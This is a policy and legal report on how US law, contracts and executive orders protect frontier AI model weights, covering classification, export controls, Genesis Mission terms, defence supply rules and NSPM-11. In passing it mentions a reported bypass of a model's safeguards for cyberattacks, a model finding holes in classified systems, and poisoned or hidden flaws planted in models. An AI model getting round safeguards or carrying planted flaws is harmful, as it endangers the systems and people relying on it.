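Classifying the weights protects the model itself, because the restrictions follow every copy. Anyone who handles the weights must have a clearance, which requires a background investigation, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and need to know the information for their work. Contractors can normally get clearances only for US citizens. An agency may give a non-citizen limited access in rare cases, but not to top secret information or Restricted Data.

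The company needs a facility clearance too, under the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, which has been a binding federal regulation since 2021. A company cannot apply on its own, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. A start-up with valuable model weights therefore cannot get a clearance if it has no such sponsor. A sponsored company must get its key managers cleared, appoint security officials, run an insider threat programme and keep classified material only in approved places and on approved computers.

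Foreign ownership can block a facility clearance. A company must disclose its foreign ties, including foreign debts, income and directors, and any foreign investor that holds 5 percent or more of a class of its shares. If foreigners could influence how the company handles classified information, the government requires a remedy before granting the clearance. A board resolution barring the investor from classified matters may be enough for a small stake. If a foreign owner controls the company, the government may require that cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares.

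These rules matter for AI because the industry raises much of its money abroad. SB Energy, which is developing the Portsmouth campus, belongs to SoftBank, a Japanese company. It could build halls for commercial training without a facility clearance. But if running dedicated national security computing there required it to have access to classified information, it would first have to resolve the question of foreign control.

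The order provides only administrative penalties, such as reprimand, suspension and loss of access. They apply to contractors and grantees as well as officials, even when the violation is merely negligent. Prison sentences come from statutes such as the Espionage Act, which allows up to ten years for passing national defence information to someone not entitled to it. The maximum rises to life imprisonment, or in some cases death, for giving it to a foreign government with intent to harm the United States or help that government. The Atomic Energy Act also allows life imprisonment for disclosing Restricted Data with such an intent.

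### Export controls on weights

Export controls restrict who may receive an item, whether or not the government owns it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of most commercial technology. It requires a licence to export some items on its list, and for exports to some dangerous users or for some dangerous purposes. The State Department has separate rules for weapons and their technical data, which could cover a model built specifically for a weapon.

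BIS's treatment of AI models has changed several times since 2025.

| Date | Commerce Department action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule | Added the weights of the largest unpublished models to the control list, as entry 4E091 |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the rule | The entry stayed in the regulations but had no practical force |
| 12 June 2026 | Sent Anthropic a directive | Required a licence for any foreign person to receive or use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
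| 26 June 2026 | Sent a second letter | Exempted selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June 2026 | Ended the directive | Removed the licence requirement for both models |
| 19 November 2026 | Issued an interim final rule | Deleted entry 4E091 |

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, mainly to control where advanced chips went. The rule's entry 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, unless the developer had published them. Industry and US allies objected to the rule as a whole, and the Trump administration dropped it. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)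 explains that the new interim final rule removes the entry for weights while tightening controls on chips and on data centres that serve Chinese companies. The new rule is already binding, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

Weights may still need a licence in some cases. BIS can restrict any item under its jurisdiction that might reach a military intelligence user in countries such as China or Russia, and it can do this by writing to a single company. It generally cannot restrict published weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish.

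Export controls also leave a large gap in security. They forbid owners to send weights to the wrong people but don't specify how to protect the weights from theft, so a company could obey every export rule and still keep its weights on a badly protected server.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 directive lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the department ended the directive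 on 30 June.

The dispute was about misuse, not stolen weights. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

The legal question was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the controls. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend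 the controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

The government's best answer is that users can copy a model by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing. It notes that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A second weakness is that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries but applied it to foreigners everywhere.

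*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would affect employees who handle them and are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, but not ordinary users, since the weights never leave the company's servers.

One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which left little for the court to block. The withdrawal does not prevent Commerce from sending a similar letter to another developer, and such letters take effect without public notice or comment.

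### Should governments classify weights?

The argument for classifying frontier weights is that they could be as useful to an enemy as many existing secrets, but the people who hold them face no comparable rules. Classification would require vetted staff, approved buildings and checks on foreign investors, and spies would face long prison sentences. It would also replace each company's own policy with one set of rules. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to classify private models, since Executive Order 13526 does not cover them.

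The most common objection to classifying a model is that secrecy slows work down. Clearances can take months, and engineers on isolated computers cannot easily use outside tools or consult colleagues. Supporters could reply that some delay is acceptable for the most dangerous models. That reply is reasonable for a military model with a few hundred users, but a commercial model serves millions of people from data centres around the world. A government that classified the commercial model's weights would have to approve every one of those sites or shut most of the service down.

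Classification also reduces the number of people who can look for faults. Anthropic had the US and UK governments, several private organisations and its own staff test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. A government could give some outside testers security clearances and let others query the model without giving them the weights. But researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, and many of the best are foreign or work at universities without secure facilities. This is a serious drawback, because an undetected fault can do harm even if the weights never leak.

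The third objection is about staff. Rozenshtein warns that even export controls on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a model's problems and make it very difficult for American companies to recruit abroad. Classification would be harsher because clearance rules leave much less room for exceptions, whereas Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction with one letter. Supporters can answer that foreign staff could do other work and that a smaller trusted team is safer. This answer is better than it first appears because few people need to read the weights in full, but it fails if secrecy rules also cover training methods that hundreds of engineers use every day.

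Classification would not stop distillation either, unless the government also restricted public use of the model. The White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in April 2026. Its memorandum NSPM-11 is less restrictive than classification. It directs the defence secretary, the NSA director and other officials to work with companies on protocols against theft and copying, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). This keeps foreign staff and outside testers involved, but a company can decline to follow the protocols unless a contract or another law requires it to.

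The case for classification is strongest for models trained on secrets or built for military and intelligence work, and the government can already classify those. Classifying general-purpose commercial models has much greater drawbacks. Security requirements that apply directly to the weights would bring many of the same benefits without making every user and tester a security risk.

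## Who secures AI developed jointly with national laboratories or on government land?

When a company and a national laboratory build AI together, the laboratory's contractor protects what is on the laboratory's computers, and the company protects what is on its own. Their agreement has to settle who protects everything else. A company that only rents government land protects its models much as it would anywhere else, unless its lease adds security requirements. The Energy Department wrote new terms for joint projects in 2026. The clearest of them control who may receive a jointly built model, not how it must be protected from theft.

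### The Genesis Mission

The main joint programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The order puts the Energy Department in charge of the American Science and Security Platform. The platform will link the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train models for particular sciences and build AI agents that plan and run experiments.

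The department set up a consortium for outside partners in February 2026, and more than a dozen federal agencies now take part in the mission. In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion to the consortium in AI tools and computing credits rather than cash, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. The credits presumably let scientists work on the companies' own machines, so some of the mission's data and models may end up outside the laboratory sites.

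The government's own grants are smaller. The department offered research teams $293 million, and large teams had to include a private partner to apply. Wilkinson notes that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 awards. By October the programme had 297 projects, including 12 new ones that share $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Dille's *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (2026) reports that the department is also deploying AI agents across its laboratories and wants to build a broader network.

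Three sections of the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) set out the security duties. The table lists each one alongside what the department has done publicly.

| Section | What the energy secretary must do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | Run the platform under the applicable rules on classification, supply chain security and federal cybersecurity | Existing rules apply; the order sets no deadline for more |
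| 3(d) | List the first datasets and models, track where they came from, and plan how to bring in outside data securely | Due on 24 March 2026; no duty to publish |
| 5(c)(i) | Write standard partnership, data-use and model-sharing agreements | Sample agreements published in July 2026 |
| 5(c)(ii) | Set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets | Standard data and patent terms published in July 2026 |
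| 5(c)(iii) | Set uniform, stringent cybersecurity standards for outside partners who use data, models or computers | No published standard is known |
| 5(c)(iv) | Vet users and partners to "the highest standards" | Vetting terms in the sample agreements and in a laboratory contract |

Section 3(b) adds little, because the platform is a federal system and the general information security rules already cover it. Section 5(c)(iii) matters most for model weights because it covers models and computing environments as well as datasets, and it applies to the partners that the general rules may not cover. It has no deadline either.

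The Genesis Mission executive order binds the energy secretary. It places no obligations on private companies, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Trump Launches AI “Genesis Mission”* (2025), and nobody can go to court to enforce it. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, adds that an executive order cannot provide new money or legal powers. By the mission's first anniversary, its director, Darío Gil, had been asking Congress for more funding for months (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). Security work has to compete for that money with supercomputers and research grants.

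The secretary must also report to the president every year, starting by 24 November 2026. The report must cover the platform's capabilities, its users, its scientific results and its partnerships with companies. The order does not require it to cover security incidents or progress on the cybersecurity standard.

### How a duty reaches a company

The department passes security duties to companies in stages. Suppose a start-up works with Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, to train a model with Genesis funding.

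In July 2026, the Department of Energy revised its order on cooperative research and development agreements. *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026) requires work under these agreements to comply with the laboratory's contract with the department, including its acquisition clauses. The order also calls for oversight in proportion to risk, including risk to national security.

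The laboratory's contract turns those directives into obligations for the management and operating contractor, which at Fermilab is FermiForward Discovery Group. Clause H.46 of Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), written for Genesis projects, makes FermiForward responsible for including the Genesis terms in every subcontract (known as flow-down). The clause applies only to work under one funding announcement, so the laboratory's other AI projects do not get these terms automatically.

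Finally, the start-up accepts the subcontract and negotiates an AI Bridge Agreement with the laboratory. This is a form of cooperative research agreement that divides the rights to whatever the project makes. If the start-up hires a subcontractor who will see unpublished data, it must in turn pass the access restrictions on to that subcontractor.

A company that leads its own team signs directly with the Department of Energy, using a form from the department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). An "other transaction" is not legally a purchase, grant or cooperative agreement, so it doesn't include the usual clauses for those. The department can move faster this way and attract companies that dislike government paperwork, but it has to write in any security term that the law doesn't already impose.

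### What the Genesis terms require

Both routes have nearly identical vetting rules. Foreign entities need a waiver to take part, as do companies that China, Russia or another listed country owns or controls. All work must happen in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise. The people named in an application must disclose their other funding and foreign connections, and report most changes within 15 business days. New people need the department's approval before they start. If a review finds a risk, the department can exclude someone, limit access to data or end the agreement, and the company cannot appeal the review's result.

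These checks on foreign influence are serious but much lighter than a security clearance. They would catch a researcher with an undeclared post at a Chinese university, but would be less likely to catch an engineer with no foreign ties who takes a bribe.

The rules on sharing depend on whether a project is open or proprietary. The standard data terms for open projects encourage the team to publish. For proprietary projects, clause H.46 restricts the model. Its definition of an "AI Artifact" explicitly includes a model's architecture, parameters and weights, and the partners must settle who has rights in each artifact. The project's unpublished weights should also count as "Non-Public Data", because the clause defines data as recorded information in any form.

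During the project and after it ends, the company needs written approval before it gives such data to an entity with any ownership, interest or control from a listed country. For two years after completion, it also needs approval to share the data with entities that have owners from any other foreign country. Read literally, the two-year rule covers any firm with even one foreign shareholder, which would include a large part of the AI and cloud industries. The department may have to approve exceptions constantly or leave the rule unenforced.

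Neither restriction applies to a free licence for the general public, such as an open-source licence. A team that gave its model to one Chinese company would breach the contract, but it might comply by publishing the model for everyone, including that company. This exemption is sensible for a model that predicts the properties of alloys, but it would be a bad rule for one that could help someone build a weapon. The department would have to rely on classification or export controls to stop the publication of such a model.

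The clause is less clear about a model that the company brings to the project. H.46 defines "AI Artifact" twice, once to include anything the partners use in the project and once to cover only what they develop during it. The restrictions on transferring rights apply to what the project generates. They therefore probably don't cover a company's existing frontier model, but they do cover a version that the team trains further on laboratory data. A careful company would settle this in the Bridge Agreement before uploading anything.

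For up to five years, or longer if the department agrees, the government must also keep properly marked model data from a proprietary project within government and its contractors. After that it can use the data without restriction. Five years of secrecy is ample for most model weights but may be too short for a good training method.

The penalties for breaking the access rules are mostly contractual. An unauthorised transfer is void, and the government may remove the confidentiality markings from the company's data. But voiding a transfer does not delete the recipient's copy, and removing the markings could spread the data further. The clause also ends all access immediately if a company is failing financially and the department sees an unmanageable risk that its data will reach a listed country. This is useful because a bankrupt start-up's model may be its most valuable asset, and its creditors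 will want to sell it to the highest bidder.

All these terms bind the companies that sign them, and they cover the model as well as the data around it. But like export controls, they govern who may have the model, not how to protect it from theft. Technical safeguards could come from the data-use and Bridge agreements that each team negotiates, or from the uniform standard that section 5(c)(iii) requires. If they come only from negotiation, protection will vary across the 297 projects, and attackers can choose which to target.

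### OpenAI's model on Venado

The arrangement at Los Alamos predates the Genesis Mission and works differently. OpenAI's o3 was already a finished commercial model when it went to the laboratory, so the partners had to decide how to secure a copy of existing weights rather than how to divide new ones.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of an OpenAI model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Staff installed the model on the Venado supercomputer, which has no connection to the wider internet. Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research, and began using it for weapons research after Venado moved to a classified network in August. They can now use it from their own desks.

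OpenAI and the laboratory both hold the weights, but only the laboratory's contractor, Triad, can access the copy on Venado. OpenAI cannot monitor the machine remotely as it would its own servers. It has kept more control in its work for the Defense Department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a "cloud-only deployment" in which the company runs the safety systems itself. A cloud service lets OpenAI monitor use and withdraw the model. At Los Alamos, it gave up both abilities to gain the protection of an isolated network.

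The scientists who use Venado for weapons work need security clearances. Some OpenAI researchers also have clearances, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that those researchers would consult on AI safety. It also promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security. But a clearance does not give its holder access to everything on a classified network, so OpenAI's researchers may review a type of work without reading the scientists' questions. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner in the deployment, but any continuing role it has isn't public.

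Responsibility for a leak depends on what leaks. If a scientist's questions about plutonium leaked, the law would be fairly clear. Triad would answer to the Energy Department under its contract, the energy secretary would remain accountable for the system, and the person responsible for the leak could lose their clearance or go to prison.

The answer is much less clear if someone stole o3 itself. The weights are probably not classified. Triad would have failed to protect them, but OpenAI would suffer most of the loss. Whether OpenAI could recover anything from Triad or the government would depend on the agreement between them, and no public version of its liability terms is known. The Genesis terms cover only projects under their own funding announcement, so they would not apply.

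OpenAI would also struggle to prove where the theft happened. The company has other copies of o3, and a stolen file might look the same whichever copy it came from. OpenAI could make tiny changes to the weights before delivery so that each site's copy is identifiable. The partners could also agree to presume, for example, that Triad is liable if its access logs are incomplete.

The classified network that protects weapons data also protects the weights, which makes these gaps less alarming. At its highest security level, RAND recommends keeping weights on a fully isolated network in most circumstances. The Los Alamos copy of o3 may be among the best protected. By late 2026 o3 is also far from the frontier, so a thief would gain little from it. The gaps would matter more if a laboratory received a new frontier model on the same terms. Los Alamos planned two more AI supercomputers for 2026,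 one of them for weapons research.

### The "grey zones" around nuclear laboratories

CSIS argues that joint AI work creates "grey zones" around nuclear research. Weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the infrastructure used to develop AI is not. Engineers prepare data in staging areas, train models on shared clusters and exchange files through cloud services, often in less restricted parts of a site. An intruder there could reach both a company's model and weapons-related work.

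CSIS's concern that joint work gives attackers more ways in is plausible, because each new partner needs accounts, connections and copies of data. The Genesis Mission depends on this kind of sharing. CSIS's other concern, an excessive response to commercial spying, is more speculative. CSIS itself sees a possible benefit in such a response, since a state that fears severe retaliation may decide not to attack.

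CSIS also warns that closed networks are not immune. A US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that the tool broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing this to the head of the National Security Agency. The agency declined to comment. Warner's claim is second-hand, and its significance depends heavily on where the tests began, because a model that starts inside a closed network has already got past the network's main defence. Even so, the report suggests that an isolated network could offer little resistance to an insider with a capable model.

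Supporters of the laboratories can point to the laboratories' experience. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal scholar who used to work at Lawrence Livermore, told Scientific American that weapons research and basic science have already given the Energy Department the right infrastructure for a large AI project. He was explaining why the department should lead the Genesis Mission, not answering CSIS, but the point is relevant. State hackers would pursue frontier models wherever companies kept them, and the laboratories have dealt with foreign spies since the 1940s. CSIS accepts that joint work also has benefits, such as AI that finds faults in the nuclear stockpile or detects intruders.

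Moving Venado to a classified network took it out of the grey zone and is the best answer to CSIS, but according to Vox it also cut off a number of scientific projects that were under way. The Genesis Mission cannot move its whole platform to a classified network, because universities and companies need to use it.

As a middle course, CSIS recommended checking the identity of everyone who joins the shared system and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. The vetting requirement in the later Genesis order covers much of the identity checking. Deciding which data is too sensitive to share takes hundreds of decisions about individual datasets. Those decisions are difficult because harmless datasets can become sensitive when combined.

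### Private data centres on federal land

Data centres on Energy Department land raise a simpler question, because the department provides the site and the tenant provides almost everything else. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, told the Defense and Energy departments to offer sites for frontier AI data centres. The leases would have required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply chain security, including protection of model weights. The order also planned for government evaluation of the models on these sites. President Trump revoked it in July 2025, before the Energy Department had invited bids, so those terms never bound a tenant.

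The Trump administration kept the idea of leasing federal land but gave security less prominence. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites and asked industry about likely challenges, including physical security and cybersecurity. It suggested that leases could make tenants bear all the costs and liabilities of building and running the data centres. It did not propose a standard for protecting model weights.

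In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites, and it invited bids between September and October. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* describes the leases as "as is, where is", meaning that tenants take the land in its present condition. The tenant builds, runs and eventually dismantles the data centre. The department's selection criteria were technological readiness, financial viability and detailed plans for permits. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects at Savannah River* (2025) lists the same three for its own site, with no mention of security. Both sources summarise long documents, and a lease can include terms they omit.

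The department has moved furthest at Portsmouth, which was on the list of 16 but not among the four.

| Site | Bids due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Not one of the four solicitations | Lease to an affiliate of SB Energy for a campus of up to 10 gigawatts; first 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 30 January 2026 | Brookfield to develop and operate a campus, due for completion in 2031 |
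| Savannah River, South Carolina | Early December 2025 | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for 1 gigawatt; no final award announced |
| Idaho National Laboratory | 7 November 2025 | Selection expected by 19 December 2025; outcome unconfirmed |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1 December 2025 | Outcome unconfirmed |

The clearest public security condition is at Savannah River, where any agreement with Amentum depends on safety and security evaluations. This is reasonable for a site that supplies tritium for nuclear weapons. But the evaluations may focus on whether the data centre endangers the nuclear site, and the department could complete them without assessing whether the tenant can protect a model from a foreign intelligence service.

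The tenants are not government suppliers either. Perkins Coie notes that the department was not buying goods or services through any of the four solicitations. Therefore, neither the federal information security act nor the security clauses in government purchasing contracts apply to a tenant that trains its own model for its own customers.

A lease would be a good place to set a security standard. The lease could require a particular RAND security level, or at least an outside audit. Developers would accept some conditions because the government is offering land that is hard to find elsewhere, with room for new power stations. The main objection is that a developer can build on private land without these conditions, though this becomes less of a concern as sites with enough electricity become scarcer. Timing is a more practical problem, because defences against top state hackers affect the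 building's design and the choice of hardware, and are expensive to add later. At Portsmouth, the department can avoid that expense by agreeing on the defences before construction of each hall.

No security clause from the Portsmouth lease is publicly known. If the lease has none, only OpenAI's own policies and whatever law applies to private developers would protect its newest model there, even if federal rules covered a neighbouring hall.

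## What must suppliers of military and intelligence AI do?

A company that supplies AI to the US military must protect the unclassified government information it handles, report break-ins within 72 hours and pass these duties on to its subcontractors. The duties come from its contract and rarely cover the weights of a model it built for the general market. In December 2025 Congress ordered a security framework that would cover weights, but no published version is known. The White House has since separately demanded that no supplier be able to switch off or alter an AI system the military depends on.

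### The standard defence clause

Most contracts with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, include DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause from the department's supplement to the government-wide purchasing rules. The clause protects "covered defense information" that the department hands over or that the contractor produces or stores while doing the work. Most of this is controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard, such as the repair manual for a fighter jet.

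A contractor must follow NIST SP 800-171 on any of its computers that hold this information. The department still uses Revision 2, which has 110 requirements, including multifactor login, encryption and logs that show who did what. NIST wrote them to keep information confidential, so they do more to prevent the theft of a model than to detect tampering with it.

The contractor must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. It must also keep copies of the affected computers' contents for at least 90 days and let the department's investigators examine them. A company with poor monitoring may never have to report a theft, because it may never discover it.

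The contractor must put the same clause in any subcontract that involves covered information. If the contractor stores the information with an outside cloud company, that company's security must be equivalent to the government's moderate baseline for cloud services.

### Whether a company's weights are covered

What suppliers must do depends mainly on whom they made the weights for. The Department of War's *About CMMC* quotes the regulatory definition of controlled unclassified information, which covers information that the government creates or possesses and information that others create or possess "for or on behalf of the Government". The same regulation excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems if it neither came from the government nor was made for it. The clause therefore doesn't normally cover a general-purpose model that a company trained with its own money and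 data, even if the Pentagon is a customer.

If a company trains its model further on controlled repair manuals under a defence contract, it should treat the new weights as controlled, because it makes them for the government and they may reproduce parts of the manuals. Even if no category of controlled information fits, the weights should count as "federal contract information", a broader class of unpublished material that a company receives from the government or generates for it. But companies need to apply only 15 basic safeguards to this class, and these would not stop a competent thief.

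Contracts often leave this kind of question open. Several industry groups told the department in 2026 that unclear marking of controlled information was one of their biggest costs, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a record kept by a company that sells compliance software. Adapted weights lack the long history of marking that repair manuals have, so an agency that wants them protected should name them in the contract.

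The clause does not apply to every sale. The department does not use it in contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, so a model file that a company sells unmodified to everyone might be exempt. An "other transaction", such as Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, includes the clause only if officials add it.

### Cloud impact levels

The department has a separate scale for clouds that hold its own data and programs. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the department's networks, assesses each cloud service and authorises it for a particular impact level:

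- **Level 2** is for public and other low-risk information.
- **Level 4** is for controlled unclassified information.
- **Level 5** is for more sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems.
- **Level 6** is for information classified up to secret.

The department merged levels 1 and 3 into the others, and top secret work requires clouds that this scale doesn't cover. Higher levels require more isolation. At level 5 the provider must separate federal customers' systems from the public's, and level 6 requires a closed network and staff with security clearances.

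The security controls for an impact level protect everything in the cloud, including a commercial model's weights. But officials choose the level by the sensitivity of the government's information, not by the value of the model, so they could run a frontier model at level 2 if they used it only to draft press releases. The authorisation also doesn't cover the supplier's other copies of the weights. A thief who could not get into a level 6 cloud might be able to steal the same weights from the company's research servers.

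### CMMC and the end of outside checks

For years the department relied mostly on contractors' word that they followed SP 800-171. In 2020 it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to make sure they complied, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). CMMC adds a check on existing safeguards, and a company must reach the level a contract requires before it can win that contract. Level 1 covers the 15 basic safeguards, level 2 covers the 110 in SP 800-171, and level 3 adds protection against the most capable attackers.

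The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and requires companies to assess themselves. A second phase, due a year later, would have required many companies at level 2 to hire an accredited outside assessor. The department suspended it on 13 July 2026, saying in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Level 3 assessments are on hold too. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) stresses that the underlying duties remain, including those for cloud security and incident reports.

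The department had practical reasons to stop. Secureframe reports government estimates that outside certification cost a small business about $593,800, compared with $388,600 for a self-assessment. In March 2026, only 103 firms could carry out the outside assessments, and they had certified 1,074 companies in an industry of at least 200,000.

However, self-assessment is weak evidence of security. In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the Navy for almost four years without meeting the cybersecurity terms of its contracts. Government assessors scored it at minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110. An AI company has its own reasons to protect valuable weights, but its subcontractors may not.

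Large contractors can still set stricter terms for their own suppliers. L3Harris Missile Solutions, for example, had told suppliers to prove by 30 July that they had any certification its defence contracts required, and the suspension did not require it to drop that demand. The department's reform team received about 1,100 responses to its request for ideas. By late October the team had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

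CMMC does not apply to classified systems. Companies that supply those systems, including most that work for intelligence agencies, need security clearances and approved facilities. A cleared defence contractor must also report a cyber incident on a classified computer immediately, rather than within 72 hours. Each classified contract comes with a specification of what information is classified, which is the natural place to state whether the model's weights are classified.

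| Rule | General-purpose weights | Weights adapted on controlled data | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Normally outside | Probably inside | Binding through the contract |
| NIST SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Normally outside | Probably inside | Binding when a contract requires it |
| CMMC | Normally outside | Probably inside | Self-assessment binding; outside assessments suspended |
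| Cloud impact levels | Only the copy in that cloud | Only the copy in that cloud | Binding for clouds that hold the department's data |

### Section 1513

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act would change the second column of that table. It requires the defense secretary to develop a cyber and physical security framework for AI that the department acquires, and then to make suppliers follow it. Section 1512 covers the department's own policy. Section 1513 already binds the secretary, but companies don't have to comply until the department puts the requirements into contracts.

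*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) covers an acquired AI system and "all associated components" of its development and deployment. These include model weights, source code, training data, software for testing trustworthiness, and details of the methods and algorithms used. The framework could therefore protect algorithmic insights as well as weights, which few other rules do. It also applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology under a contract "or other agreement" with the department, which should include other transaction agreements.

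The framework must address several ways an AI system can go wrong:

- staff who steal, leak or sabotage it, and staff who lack training in AI security;
- counterfeit parts and poisoned training data;
- deliberate tampering;
- theft or accidental exposure of the system or its data;
- weak monitoring and incident reporting.

This list is much better suited to AI than SP 800-171, because it gives sabotage as much attention as secrecy.

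Congress told the department to scale the requirements to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. The department must give priority to the most capable systems, which the most skilled attackers are most likely to want. The strictest requirements must protect these systems at a level similar to that of national security systems. The rules should also fit the task, so a company that only stores a model need not meet requirements written for companies that train models.

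The word "acquired" is likely to cause trouble because it is unclear whether the department acquires a model when it buys access to a commercial chatbot. The inclusion of companies that host AI suggests that it does. The strictest requirements could then reach the servers from which a company serves millions of ordinary customers, and even the offices where its researchers discuss training methods. A company that earns little from defence might give up its military customers instead of rebuilding its security. But if the framework covered only the military's copy, a spy could steal identical weights from the public service.

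Under Section 1513, the department must weigh the benefits of each requirement against the harm of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favour speed, citing a January 2026 memo in which defense secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They urge Congress to check that the department weighs these rigorously.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the act sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The department only had to send Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether it did. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes such as CMMC as far as feasible. Four weeks after the update was due, the department suspended most of what was still planned for CMMC, so the AI rules may have to wait for its replacement. CMMC took more than five years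 after its creation to appear in contracts.

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill in July, but the Senate's stalled, and the bill was still not law in early December. A House Armed Services Committee summary describes a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. A later text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a trial of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems. Neither measure would supply the missing standard for suppliers. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that a separate Senate bill would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but that its guidance for them would be voluntary.

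### NSPM-11's terms for vendors

The rules described so far protect AI from outsiders, but the White House also treats the supplier as a possible threat in NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

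The memorandum binds agencies, and companies become bound by its terms when they sign contracts containing them. It bars companies from possessing "the capability" to switch systems off, which is stricter than a ban on doing so. A supplier that still ran the servers would not meet that test by promising not to use the capability. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the department is hard to reconcile with a literal reading. Agencies might accept such a service if the contract gave them a backup or limited the supplier's access.

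A literal reading also poses security risks. The surest way to stop a supplier from disabling a model is to put the weights on government computers, which creates another copy to guard. Requiring approval could delay urgent repairs too. If a supplier learned that someone had planted a hidden flaw in a model already in use, it would have to ask before withdrawing the model, although a good contract could approve emergency fixes in advance.

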